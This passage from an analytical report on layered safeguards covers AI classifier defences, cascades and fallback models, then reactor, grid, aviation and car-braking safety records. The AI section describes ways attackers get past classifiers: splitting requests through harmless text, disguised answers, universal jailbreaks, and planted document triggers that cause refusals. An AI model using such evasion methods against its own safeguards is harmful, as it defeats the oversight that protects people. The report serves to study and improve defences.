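Trained refusal stopped only an eighth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The input classifier stopped six sevenths of the rest, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of what remained. This comparison puts trained refusal at a disadvantage, because the participants had often reworded their questions to look innocent. Even the model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to only 16% of the questions. The figures don't show whether the layers fail independently, which would require testing each layer alone on the same prompts.

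### Examining the answer together with the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, reports two weaknesses found in later tests of this design. Attackers could scatter the parts of a request through harmless text, or have the model answer in disguised terms that made sense only alongside the request. Each classifier examined only one half of the conversation, which made the two layers different but meant that neither assessed the request and the answer together.

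Such disguises also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 49% under one disguise and 32% under another. The variation worried the researchers, because an attacker may find a disguise that lowers the score even less.

Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which examines the answer together with the request. They then reduced the compute it needed in two steps. The table compares the four systems. An attack counts as successful if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

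| System | Successful attacks | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the security gain. If the first and last systems were equally easy to defeat, a split at least as favourable to the last one would occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers also changed some questions and rewards between campaigns.

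Cunningham and colleagues contrast the last system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that difference does not come from the new design. All these rates include justified refusals, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic wrongly refused. Anthropic measured all of them itself.

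Adaptive attackers, who change their approach after each failure, have defeated layered safeguards. For example, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system in the table.

### How a cascade changes errors and cost

The last two systems are cascades, in which a first stage that uses little compute checks all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. If the user gets a refusal only when both stages flag the exchange, the cascade follows the both-of-two rule from the shuttle example.

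Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. The first stage costs a third as much to run as the second. It flags 10% of harmless requests and misses 2% of harmful ones. If the second stage examined every request, it would flag 0.1% of harmless ones and miss 5% of harmful ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 2 | 100,000 | 0.33 |
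| Second stage alone | 5 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| Cascade, errors independent | 6.9 | 100 | 0.43 |
| Cascade, errors overlap completely | 5 | 1,000 | 0.43 |

The first stage's 100,000 false alarms are acceptable because nearly all of them lead only to a second check. Average compute is 0.33 for the first stage plus 10% of 1.00 for the second, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total. Cunningham and colleagues report the same share for their two-stage system, which had about the same ratio of compute between stages and sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

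The cascade's effect on errors depends on how much the two stages' errors overlap. If the errors are independent, the cascade refuses a tenth as many harmless requests as the second stage alone but misses more harmful ones. If they overlap completely, it makes the same errors as the second stage alone with less than half the compute. The designers of the real two-stage system set its second stage and the single exchange classifier to flag the same share of a public set of conversations. The two-stage system then refused 0.036% of traffic and the single classifier 0.038%. This suggests that the overlap was large, but the comparison is not exact because the classifiers came from different models.

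The first stage of the latest system is a probe, which adds almost no computation because it uses activations the primary has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate model. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the computation per request is about 0.055 on the scale above, an eighth of the two-stage figure.

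A probe makes a new decision at every token, so a single high reading could stop a long harmless answer. To prevent this, the researchers averaged its score over 16 tokens during training, much as the shuttle's designer can require several alarms in a row. In use, the probe applies a similar running average to its scores.

At the second stage, the system adds the probe's score and the classifier's, weighted 55% and 45% respectively. In tests on recorded attacks, a combination of this kind let fewer through than either part alone. The probe's scores also correlated less with those of a separate classifier than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Using a different kind of evidence seems to have added some diversity, even though all of these monitors learned from the same kind of training data. But the probe depends on the primary's internals, so an attack that alters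 them could affect both layers.

### Fallback models in place of refusals

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a fallback to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Users saw a notice when this happened. The fallback also covered suspected distillation, in which someone trains a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic offered the model underlying Fable 5 to a small group of vetted organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted.

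Unlike the baseline controller in a Simplex architecture, a fallback model is neither simple nor verified. Its safety depends on its own safeguards and on being less capable in the dangerous subject, so developers have to reconsider it as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the newer Opus 5.5 passes risky biology requests to Opus 5, while Opus 5 passes risky cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 uses a cascade of a probe and a second model, and that it switches to its fallback model on cybersecurity requests less often than Fable 5 does.

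At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier system's 0.05% refusal rate, because it covers more subjects and counts sessions instead of requests. For example, if a session has 20 requests and each has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of sessions will contain at least one.

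The average is also a poor guide to what particular groups of users experience. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic warns people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect "high fallback rates". According to an article on longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found in early testing that Fable 5 handed Opus 4.8 routine defensive tasks such as incident response. This is one expert's experience, not a measured rate, but it comes from outside Anthropic.

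A single alarm can also affect more than one answer. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker model answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and the flagged request may trigger the fallback again if it is still in the conversation. For software that uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface, the same alarm blocks the request unless the developer has set up a fallback.

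Some users also pay for false alarms. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. The charge applies to requests about biology, distillation and the development of advanced language models, where Anthropic says its false-alarm rates are lowest. Cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage are free.

Outside organisations have tested Fable 5 mainly for missed demands. Anthropic reports that a bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours and that external testers had found none on long tasks, but that the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. No outside organisation has done a comparable check of the fallback rate, because only Anthropic can see all the traffic.

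### Deliberate false alarms

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak may then unlock only requests inside the margin, not dangerous ones. In the shuttle example, this corresponds to lowering the threshold and accepting the extra stops.

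Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended response of Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's network by breaking into it | Block, until access controls improve |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding weaknesses that other tools can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
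| Benign | Debugging, analysing logs | Allow |

The false-alarm rate depends on which rows are counted as false alarms. A hired security tester whose work falls in the second row loses the service even though the classifier is working as Anthropic intended. A rate based only on the last row would omit that loss.

Anthropic and OpenAI both reduce this loss by giving verified professionals wider access. Under the threshold rule from the shuttle calculations, the layer can allow more of a verified security team's work, because the same request is less likely to be harmful when it comes from that team. The benefit depends on the verification, since a stolen account would give an attacker the same access.

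### Changes after complaints and after a bypass

Fable 5's safeguards changed several times in the months after its release. At first, Anthropic planned to reduce, without telling the user, the model's effectiveness at developing advanced language models. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company apologised after an outcry and promised to make that safeguard visible. A hidden downgrade is particularly hard to correct because users can't report a false alarm they never see.

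On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the two models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It argued that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, and that weaker models could do the same.

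Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. Anthropic reports that US government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

The suspension lasted 19 days. Even if every session with a fallback counted as completely lost, fallbacks in 5% of sessions would take more than a year to add up to the same loss of service. Withdrawing the whole system after an apparent missed demand can therefore reduce availability far more than the false alarms do.

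Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked so that it could release the model weeks or months earlier for other work. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results should now rarely trigger a fallback, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger one.

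Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no miss rate. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the 85% comes from better discrimination and how much from a more permissive boundary. The company still uses fallbacks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards for the public model and expanded verification programmes for access to the other model.

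### OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards

OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. As a precaution, the company treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring, trusted access and enforcement, according to Fortune (2026). According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests that the monitors flag may go to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but it appears to have published no measured fallback rate for this model or for later ones up to GPT-6 Astra.

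*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of a user's requests until the user completes verification or the restriction expires. Several false alarms can then disrupt work much more when they all affect one legitimate security developer than when they are spread among different people. Vaughan cites dozens of false alarms that users reported publicly. These reports come from outside OpenAI, but they aren't enough to calculate a false-alarm rate because nobody knows how many other requests went through normally.

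In July, Vaughan (2026) described renewed complaints about false alarms and an emergency rollback within four days. By then the primary model could be GPT-5.6 Sol, but the fallback was still GPT-5.2. As the gap between the two models widens, users lose more capability with each false alarm, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same.

OpenAI also delays some GPT-5.6 requests about cybersecurity or biology while it runs additional checks, and the user can retry with a faster but less capable model. A measure that counts only refusals would miss both the delays and the weaker answers.

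Developers who build agents on these models may need to add their own layers. For agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions, OpenAI advises developers to compare each proposed action with the approved scope and to have a person approve ambiguous or high-risk changes. If the review is unavailable, the agent should not act, which makes this a fail-safe design.

### False alarms that attackers provoke

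An attacker can also use a safeguard to deny service to other people. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that make a safeguard block legitimate requests, either through specially written text or through corrupted training data. The attacks were effective and hard to notice in a range of tests on public datasets, none of which involved a live service. Users can remove the trigger by inspecting the software and settings on their own computers, but they first have to suspect tampering.

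Current safeguards may be open to such attacks because they also check text that the user did not type. Anthropic notes that its classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so this text can trigger a block. The checks must cover it to detect dangerous instructions hidden in a document, but this also means that someone who controls a document can influence whether other people's requests succeed.

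Suppose a service normally refuses 0.05% of harmless requests, and an attacker places a trigger in a document that 1% of requests use. If the trigger always causes a refusal, the refusal rate rises to about 1.05%, or 21 times the normal rate. Tests on ordinary traffic would not predict this increase. If the service restricts accounts after repeated flags, affected users could also lose access for requests that don't use the document.

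## Operating records and accident reports from reactors, process plants, power grids and aircraft

Reactors, power grids and aircraft have decades of operating records, often because regulators require operators to report every activation of a safety layer. No comparable records exist for language-model safeguards. Even in the older industries, few records show which activations prevented harm and which were unnecessary.

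### Automatic shutdowns at US reactors

A scram, or reactor trip, is the sudden shutdown of a reactor. Either the protection system or an operator can trigger one. Unplanned trips have become much rarer in the United States since the 1980s.

| Period | Unplanned trips per year, all US reactors |
|---|---|
| 1988 | 285 |
| 1998 | 80 |
| 2008 | 71 |
| 2019 | 48 |
| 2021 to 2025 (average) | 41 |

The figures up to 2019 come from *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by NEI, the industry's trade association. The last row comes from *Operating Reactor Scrams* on NukeWorker, a website that compiles the regulator's data. Both sources include manual and automatic trips, and both give 69 trips for 2013. NukeWorker had listed only 19 trips in 2026 by 10 November.

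The number of reactors has changed much less, from about 110 in 1988 to just over 90 now. The average reactor therefore tripped about 2.6 times a year in 1988 and trips less than once every two years today. The median number of automatic trips per reactor fell from 7.3 in 1980 to zero in 2000.

Over the last five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to 95% power after a trip, according to NukeWorker. With 41 trips a year among 93 reactors, these recoveries take up about 1.3% of all reactor time. The protection system itself accounts for less lost availability than this, since operators spend many of those days repairing whatever caused the trip, and the reactor would have needed some of those repairs anyway.

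Most of these trips probably do not meet the strict definition of a spurious activation. If a pump that feeds water to the steam generators stops, the protection system should shut the reactor down, even though other layers would very likely prevent damage. NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* explains that staff read each event report and consider whether the shutdown was planned and whether the plant was in a degraded condition. Idaho National Laboratory sorts trips into 16 groups by the event that started them. Neither classification shows how many trips were unnecessary.

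### Why reactors trip less often

NEI gives part of the credit to better equipment management, in particular a campaign by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own oversight body, against single-point vulnerabilities. These are parts whose failure alone can shut down the plant. NEI also credits maintenance rules that prioritize the equipment most important to safety.

According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, scrams caused by generator problems rose from about two a year to five between 1999 and 2003. In 2004, INPO started sending expert teams to inspect generators, and it suspended the visits once performance had improved. When scrams rose again in 2024, INPO traced the equipment failures to four systems, including feedwater, turbine generators and main transformers.

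Feedwater pumps, turbines and transformers do the plant's useful work. The plants therefore seem to have reduced trips largely by reducing how often the protection system needed to act, without making it less sensitive. In the shuttle example, this corresponds to improving the AI driver and the brakes while leaving the checker's threshold unchanged. This approach avoids the usual trade-off between missed demands and spurious activations, but it requires engineers to find and repair the causes of the primary's errors.

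Fewer trips also seem to have made the reactors safer, since every trip disturbs the plant and relies on equipment that may fail. NEI tested this by running the regulator's risk models for six types of reactor with older and newer data on equipment failures and plant disturbances. The estimated frequency of core damage fell by a factor of 4.3 on average. Fewer disturbances contributed a factor of 3.0 and more reliable components a factor of 2.1. These figures are modelled because US plants have had too few serious accidents to measure such a change directly.

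### Process plants

Refineries and chemical plants have no public count of spurious trips as complete as the one for reactors, but the maintenance records behind the Norwegian reliability handbook allow a rough estimate. If every safe failure caused a trip, a plant with 50 of the handbook's level transmitters, each able to stop production alone, would have nearly two spurious trips a year from them. Plants use two-out-of-three voting largely to avoid such trips.

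Accident investigations provide better evidence of how false and unimportant alarms affect the people who receive them. In July 1994, an explosion damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators had faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion. There were too many for them to pick out the ones that would have shown what was wrong.

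Operators may also turn off a layer that disturbs them too often. After the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in 2010, the rig's chief electronics technician testified that the general alarm had been set not to sound automatically because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. The rig's owner defended the setting as normal practice. Ye warned about this behaviour, though one case does not show how common it is.

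### Relays on the power grid

A protective relay measures the current and voltage on a power line and opens circuit breakers when the readings suggest a fault, such as a short circuit. Relay engineers use "dependability" for a relay's ability to act on every real fault and "security" for its ability to stay inactive otherwise. Low dependability means a high probability of failure on demand (pfd), and low security means many spurious activations.

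The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, tracks failures to trip, slow trips and unnecessary trips together as misoperations. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) explains that the misoperation rate is the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection system operations.

Recent regional misoperation rates are around 4 to 6%. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations, or 4.3%, for the western region in the last quarter of 2025. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen reported a rate of nearly 6% for the Midwest in 2024, the lowest in six years, and expected a similar rate for 2025.

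These rates look much better than the shuttle obstacle checker's mainly because lightning, wind and falling branches give relays a steady supply of real faults. If real faults in the western region had doubled and misoperations had stayed at 53, the rate would have fallen to about 2.2% without any relay getting better. A low rate in a stormy year is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The rate also combines failures to trip with unnecessary trips, so it does not show whether engineers reduced one by increasing the other.

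An unnecessary trip matters most when the grid is already under stress. ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* lists overloaded lines, low voltages and instability among the possible results. When a relay disconnects a healthy line, its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload and trip too.

Something similar happened in the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the joint US-Canadian investigation, several lines in Ohio had already failed when a relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, which had no short circuit. The relay was a backup, meant to act if the protection closer to a fault did not. It compared voltage with current, and the low voltage and very high current on the line resembled a distant fault. The loss of that line started the uncontrolled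 part of the collapse. Nine US reactors tripped as the grid failed, which accounts for part of the rise in reactor trips from 73 in 2002 to 113 in 2003.

The relay followed its settings, so a better-built relay with those settings would have done the same. NERC later required utilities to set such relays to tolerate loads well above a line's normal rating. This meant fewer trips under heavy load but somewhat less ability to detect distant faults.

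### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 fighter when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not reacted. From the start, its designers made doing no harm the first requirement, not impeding the pilot the second, and avoiding collisions the third.

This order suits fighter pilots, who often fly fast and low on purpose. A system that pulled the aircraft up during an attack could expose it to enemy fire or cause a collision with another aircraft. Pilots would soon turn it off and lose its protection against flying a working aircraft into the ground, which by the Air Force's figures caused about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Earlier systems only gave warnings, and many pilots had learned to distrust them.

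Auto GCAS works much like the decision module in a Simplex architecture:

1. It compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain.
2. It predicts the path that the aircraft would follow if the system rolled it upright and pulled up hard.
3. While that path clears the terrain by a set margin, it leaves the pilot in control.
4. When the margin is about to disappear, it carries out the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

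The system rarely interferes with a pilot who is already planning to pull up, because it activates at almost the last moment. To find out how late it could activate, engineers had test pilots dive towards the ground and recover at the latest point they found tolerable. An automatic recovery would count as a nuisance only if it came before that point. The test pilots also flew attacks and low passes through mountains to see whether the system activated unnecessarily.

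Waiting leaves less room for errors in the map or the predicted path. The system also monitors the quality of its data and suspends protection when they are unreliable, and the pilot can override it. These design choices help prevent harmful activations, but they also mean the system will miss some cases where protection is needed.

The Air Force began to use Auto GCAS on the F-16 in 2014. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's manufacturer, credits it with saving more than ten pilots and about as many aircraft. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn. His aircraft rolled over and dived at supersonic speed while his instructor shouted at him to recover, and the system pulled it up.

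Such saves are unusually direct evidence of what a safety layer adds, because investigators can see from the flight data that the pilot was not reacting and where the aircraft was heading. But the count of saves depends on the judgement of people who built or bought the system, and there is no comparable public figure for nuisance activations. Pilots can turn the system off but continue to use it, which suggests that the number of nuisance activations is tolerable.

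### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board suddenly pitched down twice. In its 2011 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the cause to a stall protection function that had acted on false data.

An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too large. On the A330, three separate units send this angle and other flight data to the flight control computers. One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes, some of which gave the angle as about 50 degrees when the true value was around 2.

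The computers compared the three units' values for the angle of attack, but normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed too much from the median of all three, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to current data. This filtered out a single short spike, but the computers treated a second spike as real data if it arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. They would have rejected the faulty unit permanently if its error had lasted more than a second, but each spike was shorter than that.

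The computers classified the aircraft as close to a stall. Two functions meant to prevent a stall together pushed the nose down sharply. This happened again less than three minutes later.

People not wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. The two dives injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew. Twelve people were seriously injured. The crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

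The rule that let the spikes through was itself meant to stop bad data from causing a spurious activation. The aircraft had three sensor units and several computers, but the computers all processed the angle of attack the same way. Littlewood and Rushby note that this software had no diverse backup, and that sensor processing can therefore be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. They also report that Airbus flight control systems have apparently had no critical failure in the parts that use diverse software.

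The ATSB found no other case of this failure in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. A test programme of any realistic length would almost certainly have missed it unless testers had thought to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus has since changed the software.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people after a function meant to make the aircraft easier to handle repeatedly pushed the nose down. The function, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was included because the aircraft's larger engines tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack. It countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, and acted only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted. MCAS acted against the commands of pilots, rather than those of an erring computer, to keep the aircraft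 away from a dangerous condition.

Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the KNKT, described the first crash in its 2019 final report. Ethiopia's investigators completed a report on the second in 2022.

| | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high after a faulty repair | The left sensor jumped to about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15 |
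| Logic | MCAS used only the left sensor | MCAS used only the left sensor |
| Activation | MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew countered it most times | MCAS acted, the crew cut the power to the stabiliser and later restored it, and MCAS acted again |
| Consequence | 189 people died | 157 people died |

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. If the pilots moved it back with the switches on their control columns, MCAS waited five seconds and started again, because the sensor still showed a high angle. The design limited the movement in each activation but not the total movement over a series of activations.

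Boeing had counted on the pilots as the next layer, assuming in its safety assessment that they would quickly recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and stop it. In a September 2019 review, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In both accidents, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. These warnings made it harder for the pilots to notice what MCAS was doing.

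On the day before the Lion Air crash, other pilots flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor and landed safely after cutting the power to the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser back by hand. Investigators still disagree about why the Ethiopian aircraft's sensor failed. The Ethiopian report attributes the failure to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thinks a bird probably hit the sensor. The NTSB also thinks the report contains too little about the crew's actions.

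The original MCAS design makes sense only if an unnecessary activation is almost harmless. Spurious activations destroyed two aircraft, whereas failing to activate when needed would have made the aircraft handle less well in a rare situation. Auto GCAS can take control much more violently, but its designers gave priority to avoiding harm from unneeded activations. They also made it check its own data, while MCAS had no second reading to compare with the first.

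Boeing's revised MCAS uses both sensors and turns itself off if they disagree too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Requiring both sensors to agree is the both-of-two rule from the shuttle example, and it suits a function that the aircraft seldom needs. US authorities grounded the aircraft for 20 months, so these two spurious activations caused airlines to lose far more service than an MCAS that was often unavailable would have.

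### The objection of Perrow and Sagan

Some scholars think that adding safety layers can cause accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another too quickly for people to intervene. Safety devices are parts too, so they add interactions that nobody has foreseen.

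One of his examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. In October 1966, a piece of metal broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. Designers had added the metal late in the project to limit the effects of melting fuel.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this idea to the safety of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In the article *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he gave three reasons why an extra layer may reduce safety. The layer may introduce a hidden fault that disables or triggers several layers at once. People may become less careful because they expect another person or device to catch an error. Managers who feel protected may run the system faster or closer to its limits, which would use up the added safety.

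The accidents above support the first two reasons. The backup relay in Ohio turned an overload into the start of a blackout, and on Flight 72 a filter shared by all the computers passed on false data. On the 737 MAX, Boeing relied on pilots to catch errors from a single sensor. The operating records cannot be used to measure the effect described in the third reason, because they do not show how hard managers would have run the same system without the extra layer.

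Accident reports are a biased sample for judging safety layers, because a protection that harms people leads to an investigation report of several hundred pages, while one that works may leave only a line in a maintenance log. Judging whether layers make things worse overall requires the whole record, including the cases where they worked.

### How far the records answer the objection

US reactors gained many safeguards after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and they now trip far less often. According to the NRC, the average number of significant reactor events per year has been almost zero for more than 25 years, and reactors activate their safety systems outside tests less than once a year on average. If complexity made accidents steadily more likely, industries that keep adding layers should have worsening records.

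The grid offers some support as well. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that NERC found reliability improved measurably in 2025, even as operation became more complex. NERC also warned that new risks are reducing the margin for error, a warning closer to Perrow's view.

These trends are evidence against the strongest version of the objection, that added safeguards generally defeat themselves. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards caused the improvement, because other things changed over the same years. The NRC lists better emergency preparation, more use of risk analysis and more attention to human performance among the changes since Three Mile Island. More reliable pumps and generators also accounted for much of the fall in trips. Perrow could accept that evidence, because a plant with fewer breakdowns has fewer chances for unexpected interactions.

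The trends are also less clear for the events that matter most. A recent NRC analysis covered a decade of accident precursors, which are events or equipment conditions that made core damage more likely.

| Type of precursor | Trend over the decade |
|---|---|
| All precursors | Decreasing |
| Events that disturb the plant | Decreasing |
| Degraded equipment | No trend |
| Failures of emergency diesel generators | No trend |
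| Precursors that raised the chance of core damage to at least 1 in 10,000 | No trend |

Plants had fewer disturbances, but the data show no clear change in the condition of the layers that respond to them. Idaho National Laboratory, using data up to 2024, likewise found no significant trend in how often emergency power systems at 93 reactors fail to start. Serious precursors are so rare that a real improvement might not be visible within ten years. For the same reason, the record cannot rule out slow growth in the hidden shared faults that worried Sagan.

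The best answer to the objection probably comes from individual layers rather than whole industries. Auto GCAS has saved identifiable pilots, and its designers treated the harm it could cause as their first problem. The original MCAS could cause similar harm but had much weaker protection against its own errors. This suggests that Perrow and Sagan are right to treat each new layer as a possible cause of accidents, but that designers can sometimes keep that risk well below the benefit.

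### What these records cannot show about AI

None of the primary systems in these records is a learned model. When a feedwater pump fails because of a worn bearing, engineers can replace the bearing and expect fewer trips. A learned driving model that misreads a scene has no worn part to replace, and further training may remove one error while introducing another. The nuclear industry's way of reducing trips may therefore be harder to apply to learned models.

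A long record is also useful only while the system stays much the same. If an operator ran 1,000 of the shuttles for 14 hours a day, the fleet would need about five and a half years to accumulate 28 million hours, the period in which the A330's fault appeared once. An operator that retrained the AI driver every six months would replace it about ten times in those years. Each new driver could also change the checker's pfd, as in the experiment by Terrosi and colleagues, so the earlier hours would be only partly relevant.

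Even conventional software is difficult to assess from operating records. In *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, Liu and Ma (2026) searched US nuclear records for failures of digital control systems. They say that common-cause failures and reliable estimates for digital components remain challenges, even though the nuclear industry reports its failures unusually thoroughly.

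Some existing safety layers could be used with AI components with little change. Auto GCAS depends on the aircraft's path and the terrain, so it could in principle protect an aircraft flown by a learned model. The estimate of its nuisance activations would no longer apply, because engineers based it on when human pilots choose to pull up. A learned model might routinely fly closer to the ground than any human would, and Auto GCAS would then interrupt it much more often.

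## Operating records and accident reports from automated road vehicles

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a safety layer that works on the same principle as Auto GCAS. It uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision, and it brakes if the human driver, who is the primary, has not reacted. Tens of millions of cars have AEB, so researchers can measure its effect from crash records. Robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, have a much shorter record, but their primary is an AI.

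### Crashes that automatic braking prevents

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, compared cars that had AEB and a collision warning with the same models without them. In its 2017 study, the equipped cars ran into the vehicle ahead half as often and had 56% fewer rear-end crashes that injured someone. A later study by PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers pool data with the US government, found a reduction in rear-end crashes of 46% for cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023.

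Automatic emergency braking (AEB) fails on about half of its demands, if every rear-end crash that would happen without it counts as a demand. Its probability of failure on demand is therefore about ten times that of the shuttle's obstacle checker, but it still prevents many crashes because human drivers create so many demands.

The results for pedestrians are weaker. PARTS found only 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The IIHS found 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall but no clear difference on unlit roads at night. David Harkey, the IIHS president, told Carrier Management (2024) that the institute had for this reason asked the regulator to require tests in the dark.

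### Braking for nothing

No comparable measurement of needless braking exists, because it usually leaves no police report. The main evidence is complaints to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking while drivers were using assistance features. That month it also began investigating 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints, six of which described a collision.

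That is about one complaint for every 1,200 Teslas and one for every 6,100 Hondas. These ratios are a poor measure of how often the cars braked needlessly, because most drivers who experience a needless stop probably never complain to a regulator, and press coverage prompts others to do so.

Trucks also brake with nothing in the way, and the consequences are more serious because a loaded truck stopped on a highway is a large obstacle. NHTSA opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in 2023 after 18 complaints of such braking. According to Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Drivers have blamed the false braking on guardrails on bends and shadows under bridges.

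A manufacturer may respond to needless braking by turning off the safety layer that causes it. In October 2021, a Tesla software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. Tesla withdrew the update within hours and temporarily disabled emergency braking on some of the affected cars. It then recalled nearly 12,000 cars.

### The US rule and its false-activation tests

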